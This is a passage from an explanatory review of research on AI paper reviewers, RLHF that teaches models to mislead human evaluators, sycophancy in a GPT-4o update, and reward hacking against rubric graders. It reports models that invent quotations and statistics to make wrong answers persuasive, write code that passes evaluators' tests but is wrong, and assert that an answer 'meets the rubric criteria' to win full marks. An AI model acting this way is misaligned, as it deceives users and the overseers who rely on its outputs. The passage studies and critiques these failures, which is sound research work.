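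According to the AI reviewer, the revised paper tests a clean model on the same pictures to separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of covering part of the picture. Image quality fell by 76.4% in total. The covering accounted for 30.4 percentage points, and the backdoor for the other 46.0. If these numbers are right, the usual measure overstates the attack's damage by a good deal, and the revised paper is more correct. Rewording could not have produced this result, and the test might have shown that the attack hardly worked.

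The revision also added a way to detect the attack, but this was tested on only 15 images, as the AI reviewer pointed out. New experiments can support a paper's existing claims, but they often introduce new ones that also need evidence.

Vats and colleagues report that the program resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, weak evidence or unclear writing. It resolved only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty. This is what one would hope to see, because an experiment can supply missing evidence but can't make an old idea new. They also checked the novelty objections that remained at the end. Fourteen cited specific earlier work, and all 23 of the cited papers existed and were relevant. (In two cases, the earlier work was the authors' own preprint of the same paper, which the team counted as a valid objection.)

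An AI reviewer that searches the literature is probably harder to mislead about novelty than one that relies on the paper's description of itself. But that wasn't tested here, because the program had instructions not to present the work as a different project.

The figure of 128 is harder to interpret because it counts fixes that added new evidence together with fixes that only made the writing clearer, and Vats and colleagues don't explain how they decided that a weakness was resolved. The AI reviewer saw only the manuscript, so it could not have told a real result from an invented one. The program did run experiments, but the team doesn't report that anyone checked the results in the revised papers or asked human experts to rate the papers.

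### Choosing the best of five rounds

The rise from 5.37 to 6.53 is measured from each original to its highest-scoring later version. Vats and colleagues give the scores from every round for ten randomly selected papers, so readers can see how much this choice matters.

| Version | Average score of the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Round 1 | 5.0 |
| Round 2 | 5.1 |
| Round 3 | 5.8 |
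| Round 4 | 5.7 |
| Round 5 | 5.8 |
| Each paper's best round | 6.6 |

These papers gained 1.3 points by their best round but only 0.5 by the last. Individual scores also rose and fell between rounds. One paper started at 7 and then scored 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7, although each version built on the one before.

A paper's score typically varied by about one point between rounds. If revision had no effect and all of that variation were chance, the best of five scores would still be about 1.2 points above the average. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because the averages rise in the later rounds and Vats and colleagues report a steady rise across all 30 papers. But an author who submitted the highest-scoring version should expect a lower score from a fresh review.

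### When a second AI reviewer agrees

The same AI reviewer guided the revisions and graded them, so the program might have learned to raise that reviewer's scores without improving the papers. To test this, Vats and colleagues also had the papers scored by Stanford Reviewer, which Jiang and Ng's *Tech Overview* describes as a tool that gives researchers rapid feedback. The program never saw Stanford Reviewer's reviews, but the average score from that tool still rose from 5.50 for the originals to 6.15 for the best versions. Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved.

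The second reviewer makes it less likely that the program had only exploited the quirks of the first. But the papers that Yang and colleagues reworded also scored higher with AI reviewers that had not guided the edits, so a revised paper can score higher with a second AI reviewer without containing any new evidence.

AI reviewers also repeat each other's criticisms more often than human reviewers do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers. A revision that satisfies one AI reviewer is therefore likely to satisfy another, whether it adds a new experiment or just a reassuring paragraph.

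Both AI reviewers agree moderately well with people. Across hundreds of ICLR papers, the correlation with the average human score was up to 0.57 for Vats and colleagues' own reviewer and 0.51 for Stanford Reviewer. But most of those papers had not been revised to please an AI reviewer, and by Goodhart's law the correlation may weaken once people revise with that aim. Stanford Reviewer also didn't score the runs without reviews, so we don't know whether its scores would have improved less there.

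Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists*, draw a similar conclusion from less evidence. Their platform handled submissions to a 2025 conference and gave authors AI reviews within about ten hours. Authors updated 19% of the submissions, and the new versions generally received higher AI scores. The team calls this an improvement in quality but reports no separate check of the revised papers.

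### Why the gains can't be compared across studies

The papers in *AppliedScientist* gained 1.16 points with new experiments, while those that Yang and colleagues reworded gained 1.21 without any. The two studies used different papers, AI reviewers and rules for choosing the final versions, so these results don't show that the experiments were worthless.

A point doesn't mean the same thing to every reviewer either. Stanford Reviewer gave six of the ten originals above exactly 5.2, and when scores are that close together, a gain of 0.65 may be a big change. Rating scales can also differ, and Yang and colleagues warn against comparing gains on ICLR's ten-point scale with gains on the six-point scales of two other conferences.

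A better test would be to revise each paper twice, once with permission to run experiments and once by changing only the text, and have the same reviewers score both versions. The runs without reviews don't provide this comparison, because the program could run experiments in those too. The difference in scores would show only how much the reviewers reward new evidence, so people would still have to check whether that evidence was sound.

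### How good is the feedback?

Revising a paper in response to a criticism is more likely to make the paper correct if the criticism is right. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

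| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more significant than the best human reviewer's, but 14% to 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were judged incorrect, compared with 8% of the best human's. All three models are now about a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

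The comparison probably favors the AI reviewers slightly. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, so they had reason to pick the important ones, while human reviewers could add any number of minor ones. In total, the best human reviewers received about twice as many top ratings as GPT-5.2 (544 against 259). An author who wanted to find as many serious problems as possible would have learned more from the best human reviewer.

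Correct, specific feedback can lead to real repairs because it tells the author what to check. Reviewing a quantum physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared a formula in the text with the submitted code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions of the method the authors had used. The authors can settle this by looking up what they ran and correcting the text. One of the scientists was impressed that the AI reviewer had read the code, which they rarely did themselves because it takes so long. Other AI reviews found bugs, or test data that had leaked into training. Fixing these problems may change the results, and the authors can't know in advance whether that will help them.

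A vague complaint, such as "the evaluation is limited", gives the author nothing specific to check. The easiest response is to write a paragraph explaining why the evaluation is adequate.

Wrong feedback can also make a paper more defensible without making it more correct. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper contained an equation that did so. Mentioning the correction again in the introduction may remove the objection, but it won't change the results. The extra mention is useful if human readers are likely to miss the equation too, but it shouldn't count as fixing an error.

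Some feedback is correct but pointless. A review generated by GPT-5.2 included a request for a team of particle physicists to publish more details. The expert who judged the review said that their collaboration keeps those details internal and nobody expects them to be shared. Authors who know their field can ignore such requests, but a program that has to address every criticism may spend time on them or add text only to satisfy them.

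### When people check the papers

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared AI reviewers' preferences with those of people. They had language models write a paper on the same topic as each of 100 human-written ICLR papers. The models predicted their results instead of running experiments, and the team capped the improvements the models could report at those in the matching human paper. Three AI reviewers still scored the AI-written papers higher on average, by 0.14 to 0.33 points.

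The team then selected the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead. Two people judged each pair without knowing which paper was AI-written. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of the judgements and the AI-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

With 30 judgements, the split is 17 to 10, which could easily arise by chance if people had no preference. The team also chose the pairs where the AI reviewers' scores were furthest apart, and those scores are the most likely to be inaccurate. So the check shows that people may not share even a strong AI preference, but it doesn't measure how often the AI reviewers are wrong overall. AI reviewers also don't always favour AI-written papers, since such papers received lower AI scores than human-written ones on the platform run by Pan and colleagues.

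The ten judgements in favour of AI-written papers are also worrying because the results in those papers were made up, yet people who read only the manuscript sometimes preferred them to real research. So human ratings of the revised papers in *AppliedScientist* would be useful, but they would not replace checking the code and rerunning some experiments.

*LLM-REVal* also tested revision by having a model rewrite low-scoring papers using AI reviews. The scores of the human-written papers rose by about 0.3 points. Because the team had selected papers with low scores, some of this rise may be regression to the mean, a caution that Li, Wang and colleagues also give about their own rewrites. The *LLM-REVal* team then compared 22 papers before and after revision to see what had happened to the criticisms that no longer appeared in the new reviews.

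| Criticisms that disappeared after revision | Number |
|---|---|
| The new text addressed them | 81 |
| New text could have addressed them but did not | 93 |
| New text could not have addressed them | 56 |

Revisions had addressed only 81 (35%) of the 230 criticisms that disappeared. The 56 in the last row asked for things like new models or comparisons, which rewriting can't supply. The revisions didn't necessarily persuade the AI reviewers to drop the criticisms they hadn't addressed, since the reviewers don't raise the same points every time and some of the criticisms may have been wrong in the first place. But counting every missing criticism as a repair would overstate the number of repairs almost threefold. If Vats and colleagues counted weaknesses as resolved when their AI reviewer stopped mentioning them, the 128 could be too high for the same reason.

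Authors who want a better score from AI reviewers may also be tempted to play down the failures they have found. Li, Gu and colleagues found that AI reviewers scored papers about the failures or risks of AI models 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers on new methods that human reviewers had rated equally. Several rounds of revision did little to help the papers on failures and risks.

### Does polished writing still signal quality?

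Readers without time to check a paper often take clear, sophisticated prose as a sign of care, because it used to take effort to write. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied whether such prose is still a reliable sign of care, using papers posted to three large preprint sites between January 2023 and June 2024.

The researchers identified probable AI help by comparing the words in each abstract with those in abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They then measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they did. Review scores for more than 7,000 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

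The team concludes that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. The data support only the narrower conclusion that, among papers with detectable AI help, complex writing was no longer a sign of good research. An editor could use this finding without knowing why it holds.

The study can't show whether using AI made any paper worse, because authors chose whether to use it. Those with weak results or little time may have relied on it more. As Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge, the detector also misses people who edit AI text heavily, so the papers it flags may come disproportionately from authors who took less care. Complex writing also isn't necessarily polished, since good editing often makes sentences shorter.

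Publication and review scores also measure whether a paper convinced its reviewers, not whether it was correct. Perhaps the reviewers recognized weak research behind elaborate writing, or perhaps they disliked prose that sounded like a chatbot and marked down good research because of it. Researchers could test these explanations by giving reviewers the same study in plain and in elaborate AI-written prose, and by including some studies with planted faults.

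## Training a model on human approval

A developer who trains a language model on people's ratings changes every answer it gives afterwards, not just one text, as an author does when rewriting a paper for its reviewers. The developer may not mean to mislead anyone. By 2024, researchers knew of many cases of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. In 2016, a program playing a boat game went in circles, hitting the same target repeatedly, and in 2017, a model trained on an automatic score for summaries produced barely readable ones. But a person who looked at these outputs could see that something had gone wrong.

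In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary RLHF could also produce a model that misleads the people checking it. This was the first study to measure this systematically without telling the model to deceive or designing a reward for deception. Its models are very small by current standards, and later researchers dispute how ordinary the training was, so its numbers are best read as historical results rather than estimates for current models.

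### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The first is correctness, which requires experts with plenty of time to judge. The second is the judgement of a person who has only a few minutes, which is what developers normally collect. The third is the proxy reward used in training, which comes from a program that imitates such judgements.

Even if the proxy shares people's weaknesses, training on it won't necessarily produce answers that mislead them. The model gets its scores only from the proxy, and many tricks that raise an automatic score look absurd to a person.

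To compare all three rewards, the team needed tasks with known answers. In the first, the model answered questions about passages that averaged 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average. Both models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, had 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

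For the questions, the team tried two proxies. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to imitate. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly written two or three simple tests of their own, so the proxy for programs approved any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

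The team then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, after dropping candidates who did badly in practice rounds. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training for 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model had written them. They had 3 minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments.

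### More approval, but not more correct answers

| Task and proxy | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

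Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely moved. With the general proxy, it fell by 1.8 points (Xu, 2025, *The Policy Cliff*). The team calculated the false acceptance rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rate can't have risen just because the trained model got different, trickier problems wrong.

These figures also show which answers gained the extra approval:

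extra wrong answers approved = (change in approval + change in error rate − change in correctness) ÷ 2

With the general proxy, evaluators approved (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) ÷ 2, or 9.3, more wrong answers out of every 100. Since approval rose by 9.4, they approved only 0.1 more correct ones. If correctness stayed level for the programs, nearly all the extra approvals there also went to wrong programs. With the other question proxy, on the same assumption, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer correct ones. Their error rate was 58.5%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

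Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the people judging answers and for 90% of those judging programs, so a few gullible evaluators could not have caused the overall increase. The 90% figure represents only nine out of ten people, however, and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evaluators made no less effort with the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes for answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

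As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained the models with correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the proxies. Approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, training had not rewarded the model for arguing well, so its explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure.

### What changed in the outputs

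Even before training, the model invented evidence for wrong answers, but some of that evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its invented evidence was more persuasive. For example, one question was about what redirecting funds to open-access journals would achieve, and the model argued for the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money. Before training, it argued in general terms. After training, it supported the same answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

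At other times the model picked real lines from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so an evaluator who looked them up would find them. Its arguments also became more consistent, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model's faulty reasoning about cause and effect was harder to spot too.

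Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, yet it passed every test the evaluator thought of. The trained model's programs also had fewer separate, named parts and more tangled branching. Evaluators found the logic hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests.

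The trained model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Fixing such an error is a real repair, but if the program still gives wrong results, the fix may do little more than remove the clue that would have led someone to reject it.

Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad code. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it was not much better than guessing on the model trained on human approval.

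### Did the model see enough of the passage?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) ran the study's code for the questions with the general proxy. They reproduced the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose while correctness fell slightly. They also found that the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which may explain why its answers didn't become more correct.

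The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. The proxy did not get the passage at all. In most cases the model could not work out the right answer and the proxy could not recognise it, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded. The eyewitnesses in the 1981 experiment were in a similar position, because they could not look at the thief again.

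Chandna and colleagues repeated the training but gave both the model and the proxy the full passage. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance. However, it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose, so that part of the original result also depended on the older model or its instructions.

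The original team replied that the proxy's flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The first author pointed out that judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole passage either. Those judges, however, had other help, such as hearing an argument for the opposing answer. The reply is a reasonable defence of the proxy, since people who rate answers often can't check a long document. But it's a poor defence of hiding most of the passage from the model, because a developer who wanted correct answers would supply the text. The original paper doesn't mention that the model saw only part of the passage.

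The critique makes the study poor evidence that well-run RLHF leaves correctness unchanged. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human test, and the original evaluators, who had the whole passage, accepted more wrong answers after training. So the study still shows that a model can become better at convincing people when it can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Developers could create the same conditions without any bug by training a model on questions that are too hard for both the model and the people rating its answers.

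This criticism applies less to the programming result. The study's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but most were complete, so the model usually had the information it needed. The study also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Nobody appears to have repeated this part of the study without these limits.

### Hurried evaluators and easy tests

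The programming proxy has a different weakness, which is that it gave full marks to a program that passed two easy tests, so training did not reward the model for fixing any remaining faults. The proxy imitated the evaluators well. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at r = 0.59, compared with 0.63 between the evaluators themselves and 0.49 between true correctness and the evaluators' verdicts. But a developer who already had 34 tests for a problem would use more than two of them.

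Three minutes is also very little time for a passage that most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Even before the model was trained, evaluators misjudged more than 40% of the answers, compared with about half if they had guessed. The results for the questions therefore come from people who could barely do the task. Wen and colleagues note that the people whose ratings developers use are often untrained and may spend only a minute on each judgement, but they did not test whether giving evaluators more time or using more expert ones would have reduced the effect.

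Ratings can be unreliable even when nobody is in a hurry. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied two sets of human ratings of the kind used in RLHF. Leaving out the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people can often judge clear differences in quality, and that ratings are less reliable on questions of value, where many people have no settled opinion. Random mistakes would mostly make training less efficient, but systematic ones, such as favouring answers that include statistics, are more dangerous because a model can learn to cause them.

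### When the model has the facts

Missing information can't explain the results of a study by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*. They tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters as shopping assistants, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. A customer asked for a product with a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest option. Another model then classified the assistant's statements. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3, were:

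| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to say the product had the feature when it did as when it didn't. After RLHF, it was 1.4 times as likely, so a "yes" gave the customer much weaker evidence that the product had the feature.

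Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions about the facts and measuring the probability it gave each option. They concluded that the model's claims had come to depend less on the facts, although it had not become much more confused about them. This is more worrying than the result for shortened passages, because the correct answer was available, even if it was only "I don't know". However, the study counted false claims and did not test whether people would have recognized them as false.

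Xu explains mathematically how a model might switch from truthful answers to persuasive ones. Training favours whichever strategy earns the highest reward. Suppose truthful answers earn 0.80 on average and persuasive false ones earn 0.79. If a small flaw in the reward measure adds 0.02 to the persuasive ones, they earn the most, so a slight change in reward completely changes the behaviour that training favours. Xu proves that such jumps can happen when several strategies earn almost the same reward. Adding a bonus for varied behaviour prevents the jumps, but the model then picks the best answer less reliably.

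Xu interprets the 2024 result as a jump of this kind. That is possible, but a gradual change could have produced the same figures before and after training. The theory also assumes that training finds the best strategy, which real training may not do.

### Larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 human test with a large, current model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. The team trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, a model wrote at least 12 replies, and the person saw the one predicted to shift their opinion most.

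With Llama 3.1, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. These results pool a version with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion, so the effect is not confined to small models. But the effect was modest, and the researchers had told their models to persuade, whereas Wen and colleagues had not told theirs to.

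The false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims. Replies with more factual claims persuaded people more, and the models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rewarding a model for persuasion can therefore lower its accuracy even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones.

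Models that companies had already trained for release, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gained only 0.63 points on average from the selection, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The team attributes the difference to OpenAI's later training, but the company's methods are not public, so we can't tell whether human approval was responsible. Among models that had received the same further training, larger ones were more accurate, so size itself was not the problem.

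Training on approval has also gone wrong in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited this behaviour. It does not report whether the model also gave more wrong answers, or how much the ratings contributed.

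The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. The company had used approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the trial was likely to favour the same agreeable answers as the training.

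## Training a model against AI graders and rubrics

A program can check a calculation, but not medical advice or an explanation of a scientific idea. For answers like these, developers can replace human ratings with a grading model and a rubric written for each question. This ought to avoid some of the problems with human approval, because a grader that checks for particular facts should be less likely to reward a confident tone.

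### How a rubric score becomes a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The grading model reads the answer and decides yes or no for each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, then combine these verdicts as follows, ignoring the minus signs when they add up the weights:

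reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ weight of all criteria

In an invented example, someone asks why they are always tired, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Grader's verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely cause | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Says when to see a doctor | +2 | No | 0 |
| Recommends an unsafe dose of a supplement | −3 | No | 3 |

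The reward is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. As in RebuttalAgent's training, the model writes several answers to each question (16 in this study), and those that score above the group's average become more likely.

If the answer ends with "look after yourself" and the grader wrongly accepts this as advice on when to see a doctor, the reward rises to 1.0. If the grader makes no errors but the answer contains a false statement about sleep, the reward stays at 0.8 because no criterion mentions sleep. Mahmoud and colleagues studied both problems.

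### Credit that stronger judges reject

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. Three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers to provide a reference judgement.

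Every 25 training steps, the team tested the model on 300 questions per subject and looked for criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three judges reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the grader starts crediting criteria worth 20 points, and the judges unanimously reject 13 of those points, the rate is 65%.

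| Subject | Training grader | Agreement with the judges before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the new credit the model earned was for things that none of the judges could find in its answers. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. Their rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

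A high share of wrong credits at the start of training is not evidence of reward hacking. Suppose a model meets 25 of 100 criteria, and the grader misses 7 of these and wrongly credits 10 others, which is close to the weak grader's record in medicine. Then 10 of the model's 28 credits, or 36%, are wrong before it has learned anything. The rise in that share during training is stronger evidence, although it could partly reflect a shortage of real improvements, because once a model has learned what it can, most of its new credits will be wrong.

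Training against the weak grader did improve the medical model's answers at first. The model's reward, as scored by the judges, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 about halfway through training and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak grader's score kept rising. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors. The model's score there rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper's text gives the loss as a quarter, but its scores work out to a fifth.) With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.316.

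The results for the strong grader are harder to interpret. When the team compared all the models with human experts on another set of answers, the strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as each of the three judges did. Some of the 15% to 28% may therefore be credit that the strong grader gave correctly. The weak grader's agreement with the experts was about four to six points lower on the team's measure, so the contrast between the two graders is better supported. Each result also comes from a single training run.

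Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 criteria that graders had wrongly marked as met by the kind of mistake. One criterion, for example, requires the answer to state that blood plasma increases more than red cells do during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A lenient grader might accept an answer that gives only half of this (36% of the mistakes were of this kind), credit the answer with a claim it never makes (35%), or accept anything on roughly the right topic (29%). The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, but it still made all three kinds, in nearly the same proportions.

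Consulting three leading models at every check is expensive, so the team also looked for a warning sign that needs no judges. They showed the model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking around when the judges' scores peaked, while the grader's own score gave no reason to stop training. With the strong grader, it kept shrinking until the end of training, which seemed like a good sign.

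### A good grader can still reward a worse answer

The team then compared the medical model trained with the strong grader against the original model on 500 questions. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged the answers without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Without the rubric they also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

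| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A better grader could not have prevented this, because these judges reversed their own preference when they judged without the rubric. But it did limit the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one.

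Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. They classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. This is understandable, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer needs but not every false claim an answer might include.

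A model trained on such a rubric can score higher by writing more, and this one's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It met 42.5% of the criteria that reward including something, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the others. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which a model can add to any answer without knowing any medicine. But it also met more of the criteria that require a specific fact (33.7%, up from 21.1%), so padding doesn't explain the whole gain.

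The judges who worked without the rubric were not neutral either, because their instructions told them to pay special attention to factual correctness, count false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. If the share of false claims stays the same, an answer nearly three times as long will contain nearly three times as many of them. This may be roughly what happened, since answers that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more false claims, while the share of false claims hardly varied with these criteria.

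The 78.4% depends on a particular view of what makes an answer bad. That view is sensible for medicine, where one false claim can hurt a patient however many true ones surround it, but a doctor who wanted a full list of possibilities to check might still prefer the longer answer. No human experts compared the two models' answers, and the study doesn't show that the balance of the rubric caused the change. Testing that would require training a model on the same questions with a rubric that gives more weight to avoiding errors.

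A rubric, particularly one written by a model, can also reward a false claim outright. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected questions that demand a definite conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One asked for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. One criterion in a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be worked out scored 36.

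On 150 such questions, another model could exploit between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. These rates are unreliable because they depend on a separate judge model to decide which answers are dishonest. For the same 45 rubrics and answers, the rate ranged from 33% to 76% when the judge model or its settings changed.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

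An answer can also get credit for content that it merely claims to contain. Wang, Shi and colleagues found this in October 2026 while comparing ways to prepare a small model for training on rubrics (*OPD Before RL*). In the standard method, the small model first imitated answers by a larger one, which had seen the rubric and was told to maximise its score without mentioning the rubric. The small model then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the grader.

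One science question asked for the derivation of a formula from statistical physics. The trained model wrote that its answer covered the full derivation, was factual and clearly labelled, and was at least 7,000 words long. It added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave the answer full marks, although the derivation was missing. A model prepared differently wrote out formulas and got 0.65.

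By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75% of the model's answers for claims like these. The team had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion about content. The mean score for all 4,096 answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42, so the flagged answers lost an average of 0.54 each. A program then removed credit wherever the quotation was missing or was only a heading, which lowered the mean to 0.40.

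The new instructions changed two things, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the ban on crediting claims and how much from the requirement to quote. They may also have made the grader stricter about everything. The other training method's mean score barely moved, from 0.894 to 0.889, but this doesn't settle the question because the search had flagged only 1.7% of its answers, so the grader re-marked hardly any of them. Still, strictness alone seems unlikely to lower scores by more than 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale if the answers really contained what they promised.

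The original rubric score could also no longer help correct the problem on 41% of questions, because the grader gave full marks to all eight of the model's answers. Training compares answers to the same question, so equal scores could not favour a real derivation over an empty one.

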